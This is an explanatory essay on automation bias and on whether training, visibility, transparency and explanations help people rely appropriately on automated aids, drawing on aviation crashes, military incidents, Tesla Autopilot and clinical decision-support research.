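# Reducing automation bias by making AI visible and understood: training, transparency and experience

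## What automation bias is and how to tell whether it has been reduced

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output more than its accuracy warrants, even against contrary evidence. A pilot shows it by following a warning display when the instruments beside it read normal. So does a doctor who approves a dangerous prescription because the software raised no alert. Psychologists who studied cockpit automation described it in the 1990s, and researchers have since looked for it in medicine, driving, military targeting and everyday work with chatbots.

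Most of the systems concerned are decision aids, which recommend an answer or action that a person may accept or reject. Organisations keep a person in this role largely to catch the system's mistakes, which can't happen if the person accepts every recommendation. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped to guide, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools and that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability.

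One way to reduce automation bias is to inform users. Designers can disclose that a machine is acting, explain how it works and say how often it fails. Employers can train people on it and give them time to get used to it. Whether any of this helps depends on why people over-rely on automation, and testing it requires a measure that distinguishes better reliance from mere distrust.

### The first experiments

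Kathleen Mosier, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, of the University of Illinois at Chicago, ran much of the early research on automation bias. Mosier and colleagues defined it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a definition quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, which here means taking the machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. This can lead to a commission error, which is acting on a machine's wrong advice, or an omission error, which is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

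Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment that produced both. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced these events and recommended the response. Skitka told this group that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

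On average, the students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while the students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They could have seen that each instruction was wrong by glancing at a gauge or the map on the same screen.

As a group, these students over-relied on the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. They knew that the gauges were perfect, and they thought the aid gave correct directions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. This is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to reduce over-reliance with information, because correcting the students' belief would have meant telling them that the aid was better than they thought.

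Students who gave higher estimates of how often the aid's directions were wrong followed fewer of the wrong ones (a correlation of −0.44), which gives the hope a little more support. Skitka, however, describes the relation the other way round when summarizing the same table. Commission errors correlated more strongly (0.66) with agreement that the aid let the student off-load responsibility for the task. The 39 students answered the questionnaire after they had finished flying, so these correlations cannot show what caused what. Someone who had followed the aid all session might well say afterwards that it had taken over responsibility.

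The aid also helped students, who responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those who worked alone. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports similarly mixed effects from an experiment with prescribing software. Participants missed prescribing errors that the software had not flagged and acted on alerts that were clinically wrong, but correct alerts cut their errors dramatically. Reducing reliance on such systems therefore risks losing some of their benefits.

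### Why people stop checking

A person can make a commission error by never looking at the other evidence, or by looking at it and giving it too little weight. Skitka treats these as competing explanations, and they call for different remedies. Someone who weighs the evidence badly may need a more accurate idea of how reliable each source is, while someone who never looks may already have that and lack only the time or habit of checking. In the flight experiment, the students already knew to trust the gauges over the aid, so it seems unlikely that they read the gauges and then discounted them.

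In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies of automation bias and of complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than one should. Researchers had until then mostly treated the two separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a single model based on attention. They found that complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The operator focuses on the tasks that seem to need effort and checks the raw instruments less often, because the automated task seems to need no help. As a result, the operator may be looking elsewhere when the automation fails.

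Skitka's set-up fits this description well, because the joystick task was continuous and demanded the most attention. But the students with the aid tracked the target no better than those without it, which fits less well. Any attention they took away from the gauges did not improve their flying.

Complacency is also harder to observe than an error. An operator may check the machine's output far too seldom for months and make no mistake, because the machine has not failed yet. A researcher who counts only errors will miss this, but logs of what people opened, looked at or verified can show it.

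In their systematic review *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) disputed the idea that the bias occurs only when people have several competing tasks. They also found it in single tasks, typically in diagnosis, where verification complexity was high, meaning that checking the machine's answer took a lot of mental work. They therefore linked the bias to cognitive load in general and suggested reducing that load. However, neither task complexity nor interruptions made any difference in the prescribing experiment. Lyell and Coiera also noted that few studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition. Without a group that works unaided, nobody can tell how many of the same mistakes people would have made on their own. Skitka's experiment had such a group for omission errors but could not have one for commission errors,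 because a person with no aid has no wrong instruction to follow.

Lyell and Coiera also found, as quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), that people made significantly more automation bias errors with automation that was constantly very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. The attention account offers an explanation. Users who see automation fail now and then have a motive to keep checking and get some practice at catching failures. Users of steadily accurate automation have neither, so they are unprepared when it does fail.

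Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin infer that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. This inference goes a little beyond their comparison, because the comparison mixes steadiness with average accuracy. More automation bias also doesn't necessarily lead to worse results. Suppose one machine errs once in 100 cases and its user misses 90% of the errors, while another errs ten times in 100 and its user misses only 30%. On average, 0.9 errors per 100 cases get through with the more accurate machine, compared with 3 for the other.

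However, the finding complicates the case for experience, because a person who uses a dependable system for months may learn, correctly, that checking almost never finds an error.

### Counting good and bad reliance

People also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's advice that is good enough to follow. The goal is appropriate reliance, which is following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A measure of appropriate reliance has to distinguish four outcomes: following right advice, following wrong advice, rejecting right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

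| | User follows the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Missed benefit; algorithm aversion if it is a pattern |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

The top row of the table gives the share of right advice the user follows, which should be close to 100%. The bottom row gives the share of wrong advice the user follows, which should be close to zero. A monitoring system's silence can go into the same table if we treat it as advice that nothing is wrong. An omission error then counts as following wrong advice, just as a commission error does.

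To fill in the table, a researcher must know the true answer in each case. It also helps to record what the person thought before seeing the advice. If the person and the machine agree from the start, the researcher can't tell from the final answer whether the person relied on the advice, so the informative cases are those where they disagree.

Suppose that in a yes-or-no task, the advice differs from the user's first answer in 100 cases and is right in 70 of them. Because there are only two possible answers, the user's first answer is right in the other 30. A user who follows 80% of all advice, good and bad alike, follows it in 56 of the 70 cases where it is right and rejects it in 6 of the 30 where it is wrong, for a total of 62 correct answers.

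Now the user sees a warning that AI makes mistakes and follows only 50% of its advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. The user follows right advice in 35 cases and rejects wrong advice in 15, for a total of 50 correct answers. Over-reliance has fallen from 24 cases to 15, but the user gets 12 fewer answers correct than before.

Suppose instead that an aid helps the user spot bad advice, so that they follow only 50% of it but follow good advice as often as before. The user still gets 56 answers right by following good advice and now rejects 15 pieces of bad advice, which raises the total to 71 correct answers.

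| User's behaviour | Right advice followed (of 70) | Wrong advice followed (of 30) | Correct answers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 80% of all advice | 56 | 24 | 62 |
| Follows 50% of all advice after a warning | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Follows 80% of right and 50% of wrong advice | 56 | 15 | 71 |
| Follows all advice | 70 | 30 | 70 |

The warning and the selective aid cut over-reliance by the same amount, so they would look equally effective in a study that reported only how often people followed wrong advice.

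If *a* is the share of right advice followed and *b* the share of wrong advice followed, the number of correct answers here is 70*a* + 30(1 − *b*). For a user who cannot tell good advice from bad, *a* and *b* are equal and the formula simplifies to 30 + 40*a*, so any drop in reliance lowers that number. Distrusting all advice equally helps only when the advice is wrong in more than half of the disagreements.

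The formula also shows how much less often users can follow right advice before a remedy stops being worthwhile. If users follow wrong advice 50% of the time instead of 80%, they gain nine correct answers. They lose all nine if they also follow right advice only about 67% of the time instead of 80%. This calculation treats every mistake as equally bad, which a hospital or an air force would not do, but anyone who has the two rates can weight the mistakes by how serious they are.

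The last row of the table shows a problem with the definition. A user who follows all the advice gets 70 right, almost as many as the user with the selective aid, despite following every piece of bad advice. If that user has no other evidence, following everything is the best available policy, and it would be odd to call it a bias. Over-reliance in the full sense requires that the person had, or could easily have got, some reason to doubt the machine. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, which gave them such a reason.

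### Why stated trust is a poor substitute

Many evaluations only ask people how far they trust a system, which is much easier than constructing cases in which it is wrong. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) compared people's reported trust with their behavior. Seventeen active-duty military aviators completed four trials of a simulated multitasking job, with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. They filled in one questionnaire about their general readiness to trust technology and another about their trust in this system. The general score predicted the specific one, but neither predicted how much the aviators used the automation (every p-value was above 0.48). Their use varied with the situation instead. They handed over the more dynamic tasks more often, and complied with prompts more when their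 workload was higher.

Seventeen people are too few to rule out a moderate link between trust and use. Ranes and colleagues also measured use, for example the share of time the automation was on, and more use does not necessarily mean more misuse. Still, the result gives little support for treating a lower trust score as proof of better checking.

Confidence can also be misleading. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* summarises a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and reported less mental effort, even when they had changed a correct answer to an incorrect one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases.

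Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. People with more favourable attitudes to AI corrected fewer of its mistakes, and so did people for whom making a correction took extra effort. A questionnaire about attitudes can therefore help explain behaviour that a researcher has measured separately, but it cannot replace that measurement.

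### Two hard cases from war

Real accidents seldom fit neatly into one cell of the table, but friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003 come close. The US Army's Patriot missile defence system misclassified coalition aircraft. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, in some of the incidents the system was running in a mode that required a person to confirm the engagement. The person made a commission error by confirming it.

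The case of the USS *Vincennes* is much harder to categorise. On 3 July 1988 this US warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and helps to classify them. *Machine Failing*, an article on software in military accidents, recounts that the official US investigation, known as the Fogarty report, found that Aegis had supplied accurate data. The data showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but the crew reported it as descending towards the ship.

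Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that the crew "rejected this output", and use the case to show that algorithm aversion can also kill. Two years earlier, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita had written that the crew "did not seem to recognize the information". These descriptions are very different, because a person can reject advice only after taking it in.

*Machine Failing* gives reasons to doubt that the crew did. The Aegis display didn't show how fast altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings from different moments and calculate it themselves while fighting Iranian boats. One explanation is that someone mistook the decreasing distance to the aircraft for decreasing altitude. Another is that Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new identifying number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy plane that was landing on a carrier. A crew member who then asked about the old number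 would have got an accurate report of a descending aircraft.

So the classification depends on which account is correct. If the crew saw the right altitude and disbelieved it, they were too distrustful. If they misread the display, their error involved no judgement about the machine's reliability. If the numbers had switched, they were relying on Aegis and went wrong because they could not see what it had just done. Lessons about how far to trust the system would have helped only if the crew had disbelieved the right altitude.

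Even less is publicly known about the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed about 120 children. US forces were using Maven, a system that applies AI to intelligence data to help find and select targets. According to Newsweek's "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (November 2026), press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery" (September 2026).

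The alleged causes are different kinds of failure. If old records described the building as a military site and nobody involved had newer ones, an officer who approved the target was misinformed, and a careful officer with no computer might have done the same. It was automation bias if the system recommended the target and people disregarded contrary evidence because of that recommendation. The ignored warnings could be such evidence. An investigator would have to establish what the system displayed, what other information the officers could see, how long they had, and whether they looked at it. Until there are findings on those points, Minab is only a possible case of automation bias.

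### The argument for informing users

Governments and researchers already recommend informing users to reduce automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita call users' misunderstanding of a system's capabilities and limits a significant contributor to harm and propose qualification standards for user understanding. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train personnel to understand what such systems can and cannot do. The provision, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin quote, gives mitigating the risk of automation bias as one reason. Bengio and colleagues list accurate expectations and AI literacy lessons among the possible remedies, but note that the usefulness of such measures depends heavily on context.

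Spelled out, the reasoning behind these recommendations has four premises:

1. Over-reliance comes largely from missing or false beliefs about the machine.
2. Visibility, transparency, training or experience corrects those beliefs.
3. Corrected beliefs change what people do under real workload.
4. The change is selective: people reject more bad advice and go on following good advice.

Visibility here means the user can tell that an automated system is present, whether it is active and what it is doing. Transparency means information about how a system works, why it gave an output or how reliable it is.

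Each premise can be false even if the others are true. Skitka's results with students are evidence against the first, at least for simple monitoring tasks in which people already know which instrument to trust. If workload and the effort of checking cause most of the bias, a well-informed user will still skip the check when busy. The second premise is the easiest to test because a quiz is enough, but a good quiz result is also the weakest evidence that the bias has been reduced. Testing the third requires observing people who have other work to do, because a participant with one task and plenty of time may check everything.

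A remedy can also reduce errors without changing the user's general beliefs about the system, a possibility the argument leaves out. For example, a colour that marks an answer as doubtful may work by drawing the user's attention to that answer. A fall in errors after adding such a marker would be welcome, but it would not confirm that false beliefs had caused the errors.

Selectivity, the fourth premise, is the hardest to meet. A course that teaches people only that AI makes mistakes could correct a false belief and change behaviour on the job, yet still do no better than the warning in the worked example, which left its user with 12 fewer correct answers in 100. To be selective, the user needs a way to tell which pieces of advice to rely on.

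## Showing users that automation is present and what it is doing

Users cannot decide how far to rely on an automated system unless they know it exists. Visibility also includes knowing whether the system is active, what mode it is in, and how much authority it has, meaning what it can do without the user's consent and whether the user can overrule it.

Someone driving a borrowed car could misunderstand its automation in several ways. The driver may not know that the car has cruise control, or may think it is still on after a touch of the brake has switched it off. The driver may believe it is holding a fixed speed when it is following the car in front, or expect it to brake to a standstill when it can't. A dashboard light could correct some of these mistakes without explaining why the car has just slowed down. Explaining a system's reasoning is a separate remedy, since a user can know what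 a machine is doing without knowing why.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from aviation. For decades, cockpits have displayed whether automation is on and what it is doing, and investigators publish long accounts of the flights on which these displays failed to help.

### Modes and mode confusion

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) defines a mode as an operational state in which an automated system has a given set of behaviours, goals and priorities. Airplane mode on a phone is an example. The same button can have different effects in different modes, so a user who is wrong about the mode may misjudge what the button will do.

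Modern airliners typically have more than 20 flight guidance modes. Pilots read the active ones from short text labels at the top of the primary flight display, the screen that also shows speed and altitude. Separate labels cover the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, and the aircraft's roll and pitch. Mode confusion occurs when a crew believe the system is in a different mode from the actual one and therefore give it the wrong inputs, according to a definition quoted in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008).

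The labels are easy to see but take some work to interpret. To find out whether the automation is controlling a Boeing 777's speed, the pilot reads the autothrottle label and has to remember that with some labels, such as HOLD, the autothrottle is engaged but not controlling speed. If the label is anything other than SPD, the pilot must also read the pitch mode, which can control speed too, and then check that the autopilot is on.

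### How Asiana Flight 214 lost its speed

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. A captain new to the 777 was flying, an instructor captain was monitoring him, and a third pilot was observing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, reconstructed the approach in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) covers a talk in which two of the investigators added details.

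1. The aircraft was too high, so the flying pilot selected a mode called flight level change, expecting it to cut thrust and bring the aircraft down faster. Less than a minute earlier he had set a target altitude of 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below 3,000 feet, so the automation began a climb.
2. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. This put the autothrottle into HOLD. The display announced the change for ten seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed it.
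3. He called for the flight directors, which display steering guidance, to go off. If both had been off at the same moment, the autothrottle would have gone back to controlling speed and held 137 knots. They never were.
4. At 500 feet the speed was 137 knots, which was correct, but it was falling and the levers were still at idle. The instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed and the flying pilot at least 24. They began to abandon the landing below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away.

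The airspeed was on the display throughout, so this resembles the omission errors that Skitka's students made. GBH's *NTSB* (2014) reported that the NTSB's acting chairman, Chris Hart, said the crew had "over-relied on automated systems that they did not fully understand".

The students in Skitka's experiment knew which instruments to trust, whereas the Asiana pilot misunderstood the autothrottle. He thought it would resume controlling the speed after he moved the levers, and that it would never let the speed fall too low. The 777 did have a feature that re-engaged the autothrottle at low speed, but it didn't work in HOLD. William Bramble, one of the investigators, said that these beliefs influenced where the crew directed their attention. The crash is therefore better evidence than Skitka's experiment for the premise that over-reliance comes from false beliefs. But the evidence is confounded,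 because the crew were also tired, and Bramble named their manual workload as another reason for the poor monitoring.

Reading the word HOLD would have helped the pilot only if he knew what it implied, and few people seem to have known. FlightGlobal reported from the NTSB's hearing that the ground instructor who taught him had seen the autothrottle fail to maintain speed three times and "still didn't understand it". A US government test pilot had not understood the same feature on the Boeing 787. The head of training at a large 777 operator did not think it was widely known. According to Rosenkrans, an instructor said that the Asiana pilot was among students who had heard a warning about this exception.

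### Looking at the label without acting on it

*Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* (Mumaw and Billman, 2023) describes an experiment by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens that helps to separate failures to look from failures to understand. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a simulator while a device tracked their eyes. During the cruise, the experimenters put the automation into a mode called VNAV ALT, in which the aircraft will not begin its descent at the planned point.

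Four of the 20 pilots made sure in time that they had the right mode. Nine of the others looked at the wrong label and did nothing about it, and the remaining seven apparently never looked. Many of those whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why.

In this scenario, the mode display failed 16 times out of 20, although every pilot had it in front of them. Seven of those pilots had not looked at it, and a larger or brighter label might have caught their eye. The other nine had looked, so it is less clear whether such a label would have helped them. Mumaw and Billman think these nine either did not register which version of the mode they were looking at or did not know how that version behaves. A clearer label could fix the first problem but not the second.

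Displays can show what an automation mode will do as well as its name. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* recommends showing how the system works in its current mode and what would make it switch to another. *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* (Mumaw, 2021) proposes an extra screen that uses simple graphics to show what the automation is doing now and what it will do next.

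Researchers have also tried putting a green border around each value that the automation is controlling. A pilot who glanced at the speed and saw no border would know at once that the automation was not controlling it. In a simulator trial with 20 participants, 12 of them qualified pilots, people needed shorter glances and reported less workload with the borders than with the standard display. However, the participants only had to call out changes in the label, not explain what the changes meant. The trial also covered only flight with the autopilot engaged, whereas the Asiana pilot had just disconnected his autopilot.

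Mumaw writes that a few redesigns have reduced confusion and errors, but that the newest jets still have much the same interface. He blames economics. A manufacturer that changes the cockpit may lose the common type rating, which lets pilots fly several models on one qualification. It also takes on extra training costs and risks problems with certification. If he is right, a lack of better ideas is not the main reason mode confusion persists.

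### Airbus, Boeing and the last word

Airbus and Boeing differ on whether the pilot or the automation has final authority. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues describe Airbus's limits as "hard" because the automation prevents the pilot from making a manoeuvre that would damage the aircraft or lose control of it. Boeing's limits are "soft" because the aircraft warns the pilot, who can override the warning and exceed the manufacturer's limits.

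An Airbus crew need to know whether the protection is working, while a Boeing crew need to know when the automation has yielded control to them. The Asiana crash, which Kahn and colleagues do not discuss, illustrates the Boeing problem. The autothrottle stopped controlling speed because the pilot had moved the levers himself. That fits the principle that the pilot has final authority, but this pilot did not know he had taken over control of the speed.

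Kahn and colleagues use Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, as their Airbus example. Ice on parts of the aircraft made its speed readings inconsistent, and the autopilot shut off. The crew then put the aircraft into a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift, and never recovered. A stall warning sounded, but it was one of many alerts that together made it very hard to see what was happening. Critics also argued that Airbus's protections had made pilots too dependent on automation and eroded their flying skills.

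The crew of Flight 447 almost certainly knew that the autopilot had disconnected, but they failed to recognise the state of the aircraft, and the extra alerts made that harder. Adding information to a display can therefore make it harder for users to see what is happening if it hides the fact they most need.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that either philosophy can work if the manufacturer applies it consistently and tells pilots about any departure from it. They argue that Boeing did neither in the case they examine. They do not say which philosophy is better, and a few crashes would not be enough evidence to decide.

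### A system the pilots did not know about

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software on the Boeing 737 MAX. The new model's larger engines tended to push its nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle, and MCAS countered this by adjusting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains how the original version of MCAS worked. It became active only in manual flight with the flaps up, when even a single sensor measured too steep an angle. MCAS then moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

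On Lion Air Flight 610 on 29 October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. In the last six minutes, the automation (MCAS) pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered each push, but the last few only partly, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another faulty reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which also crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

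Kahn and colleagues present these crashes as a case of design contributing to automation bias, but that seems to misdescribe what the pilots did. The Lion Air crew fought the system until they hit the sea, without knowing what it was, so they were not over-relying on it. MCAS acted by itself on bad data and had offered them no advice to accept.

According to World of Aviation, Indonesian investigators of the Lion Air crash concluded that it was harder for crews to respond properly because flight manuals and training contained no guidance on MCAS.

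It is unclear how much harder the fault was to handle without knowing about MCAS, because another Lion Air crew had the same fault on the same aircraft one flight earlier and landed safely. The captain noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down and used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. When he reconnected it, the problem returned, so he disconnected it again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. He could do this without knowing about MCAS because he could see what the stabiliser was doing and knew how to stop it.

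The Ethiopian crew also discussed the cutout switches, which were the correct remedy, and appear to have used them. By then the aircraft was so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. The flight data suggest that the switches were no longer in the cutout position about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on all three flights did not match Boeing's assumptions. The alarms partly explain this. The bad sensor reading that triggered MCAS also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two sides' speed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser without simulating the sensor failure, so its test pilots faced none of these alarms. It assumed that crews would readily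 recognise the problem. According to NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*, Boeing's assessment allowed three seconds for a response, while both Lion Air crews took about eight.

The case for telling pilots about a system like MCAS is very strong, since a crew that has never heard of it cannot consider it as an explanation. But a mention in the manual would not have shown the pilots, amid several other alarms, that MCAS was active at that moment.

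### A system every driver knows about

Drivers know that Tesla's Autopilot is present because they switch it on themselves, but many still misjudge what it can do. It is a driver-assistance system, so the person behind the wheel is still driving, both legally and in practice. The name of its companion product, "Full Self-Driving Capability", suggests that the car drives itself.

In the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Kahn and colleagues recount that the driver had ignored multiple alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In the weeks before the crash, Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, had tested the system and written in an email that he got so comfortable he missed exits while absorbed in emails and calls, adding that this was "not a recommended use". McNeill knew he was supposed to watch the road, so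 a false belief about who was driving is unlikely to explain his lapse.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, examined nearly 1,000 crashes. In its initial investigations, it found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a role. It concluded that the design of Tesla's Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles with a software update that made the visual alerts more prominent and added checks when a driver turned on Autosteer, the steering function. The update also suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

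Tesla gave owners a written summary of the changes, which they could skip, and let them ignore some of the safety features. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new investigation into Autosteer and the update.

The recall combined a visibility measure, a more prominent alert to remind drivers of their job, with an enforcement measure, suspending the system for drivers who don't do it. If crashes fell after such an update, the total alone would not show which measure had worked. The 2016 crash is a reason to doubt that alerts are enough, since that driver had ignored several.

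### When a prediction looks like any other number

Pilots and drivers know that they are operating an automated vehicle, but automation in a hospital can be much less obvious. Software can show a model's prediction in the patient record as a plain number or as the order of names on a list, next to laboratory results and scores that staff add up from a checklist.

A hospital ward might use AI to rank patients by their predicted risk of getting worse. A nurse who thinks the list is in order of admission will ignore useful information. A doctor who mistakes the risk score for a checklist total will assume that somebody has examined the patient. A label reading "AI prediction" would help this doctor, but training on the weaknesses of AI would not, because the doctor would not know that it applied to the score.

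Automation is harder to label when it produces no alert, because there is nothing to attach the label to. Prescribing software could instead show which checks it had run on a prescription. A doctor could then tell "checked for interactions, none found" from "not checked", which look identical on a screen that shows only alerts.

Whether labels reduce over-reliance is a separate question. A fair test would need both right and wrong recommendations, which experimenters could show to two groups of clinicians, telling only one group that an AI had produced them. The label would be the same on good advice as on bad, so if it only made people warier, it would work like the general warning in the earlier worked example. It might also make some people less careful. Bengio and colleagues report a link between favourable attitudes to AI and uncorrected mistakes, so people who like AI might check a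 recommendation less once they know an AI produced it.

Showing users the automation can therefore satisfy the second premise, that information corrects false beliefs, when those beliefs are about whether a machine is involved and what state it is in. The user still has to notice the signal and know what it implies, which most of the 747 pilots failed to do. A doctor who reads the label on a risk score learns where the number came from, but when the score is low and the patient looks very ill, the doctor also needs to know how often the score is wrong for similar patients.

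## Explaining how the system reached its answer

An explanation might help a doctor judge whether an AI's risk score is right for a particular patient. If the doctor sees that the score is low because the model used yesterday's blood pressure, and today's is much worse, the doctor has a specific reason to reject this score without distrusting the others. Of all the ways to inform users, explaining individual answers is the most direct attempt to help them reject bad advice while still following good advice, as the fourth premise requires.

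### Whole systems and single answers

A global explanation describes how a whole system works, while a local explanation describes why it gave a particular output. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) gives the model card as an example of a global explanation. A model card describes a model's training data, known biases and intended use. A local explanation might list the measurements that contributed most to one patient's prediction.

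A global explanation is the same for every output, so it helps a user spot a wrong answer only if the user applies it to the case at hand. For example, a nurse who reads that a model was trained only on data from adults has reason to doubt its score for a child. A local explanation changes with the output, and almost all the studies Ziadeh and Knoche surveyed included one.

Some models, such as short decision trees, are simple enough for a person to read directly. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence*, a 2025 paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, contrasts these "white-box" models with "black-box" ones such as deep neural networks, which have too many internal steps for anyone to follow. To explain a black box, developers often run a second program that estimates which inputs mattered. *What Is the Role of Explainability in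 Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes three neural networks that classified stages of Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, each with more than 82% accuracy. The explanation program highlighted partly different brain regions for each network. A doctor could not tell from the pictures whether the networks had relied on different regions or the estimates were poor.

LLMs can write their own explanations, but these may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. This matters a lot to someone auditing the model but less to someone checking one answer. If an LLM writes that a scan shows fluid around the left lung, a radiologist can check the scan for it, even if the LLM reached its diagnosis some other way.

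### When an explanation should reduce over-reliance

The main argument for explanations is that they let users check an answer. But a user may reasonably skip a check that takes more time than it is likely to save. Suppose an AI is wrong 5% of the time, each mistake takes 100 minutes to fix, and a check catches 80% of mistakes. The check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 minutes, so a ten-minute check becomes worthwhile if an explanation shortens it to two minutes.

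An explanation can also make things worse. A fluent one can persuade the user that the AI is wrong only 1% of the time. Checking then seems to save just 0.8 minutes, so even a two-minute check looks like a waste. A long or technical explanation can overload the user and make checking slower than before. Ziadeh and Knoche report that overloaded users either accept the AI's advice to avoid the effort or avoid the system altogether, and that nobody yet understands why users respond differently.

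An explanation should reduce over-reliance when it makes errors easier to detect. How easy an error is to detect depends partly on the time and effort needed to check for it, and on the knowledge the user needs to recognise it.

People don't calculate this before each decision, but they seem to respond to the effort and stakes involved. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) described five experiments in which 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the way out of mazes. Their over-reliance on the AI depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much money was at stake. The experiments suggested that explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance because they do not make the AI's answers much easier to check.

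Like labels, explanations are of little use against omission errors, because there is usually no output to explain.

### The three levels of agent transparency

Before explanations of AI advice became a large field, military researchers were trying to help people who supervise robots and drones understand what the machines were doing. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed a model for the US Army that divides information about an agent (an automated system that acts with some independence) into three levels.

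1. **What the agent is doing:** its current state, goals and proposed actions.
2. **Why it is doing it:** its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account.
3. **What it expects to happen:** the predicted outcome, the chance of success and the uncertainty in the prediction.

One simulator showed the agent's state with a battery indicator, its priority of saving time with a clock, and a predicted delay with a red box beside the clock. A light red border marked uncertainty about an event.

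The first level largely overlaps with visibility, and the third includes confidence signals, which can work without giving reasons. Only the second level is an explanation in the ordinary sense. Chen and colleagues did not think an operator always needs all three levels. An operator in a hurry might manage with just the proposed action and its expected outcome.

They expected more information to increase workload because the operator has more to read, although good graphics and ready-made calculations could offset some of this. They aimed for appropriate reliance and did not expect trust to rise, since an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less.

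### What happened when operators saw more

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments that compared more and less transparent automation, about half of them based on this model. Results generally favoured transparency, especially where people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it and could step in. In one experiment, people using more transparent automation accepted more correct proposals and rejected more incorrect ones. Only two studies found the expected increase in workload, while the others that reported workload results found no change or a reduction.

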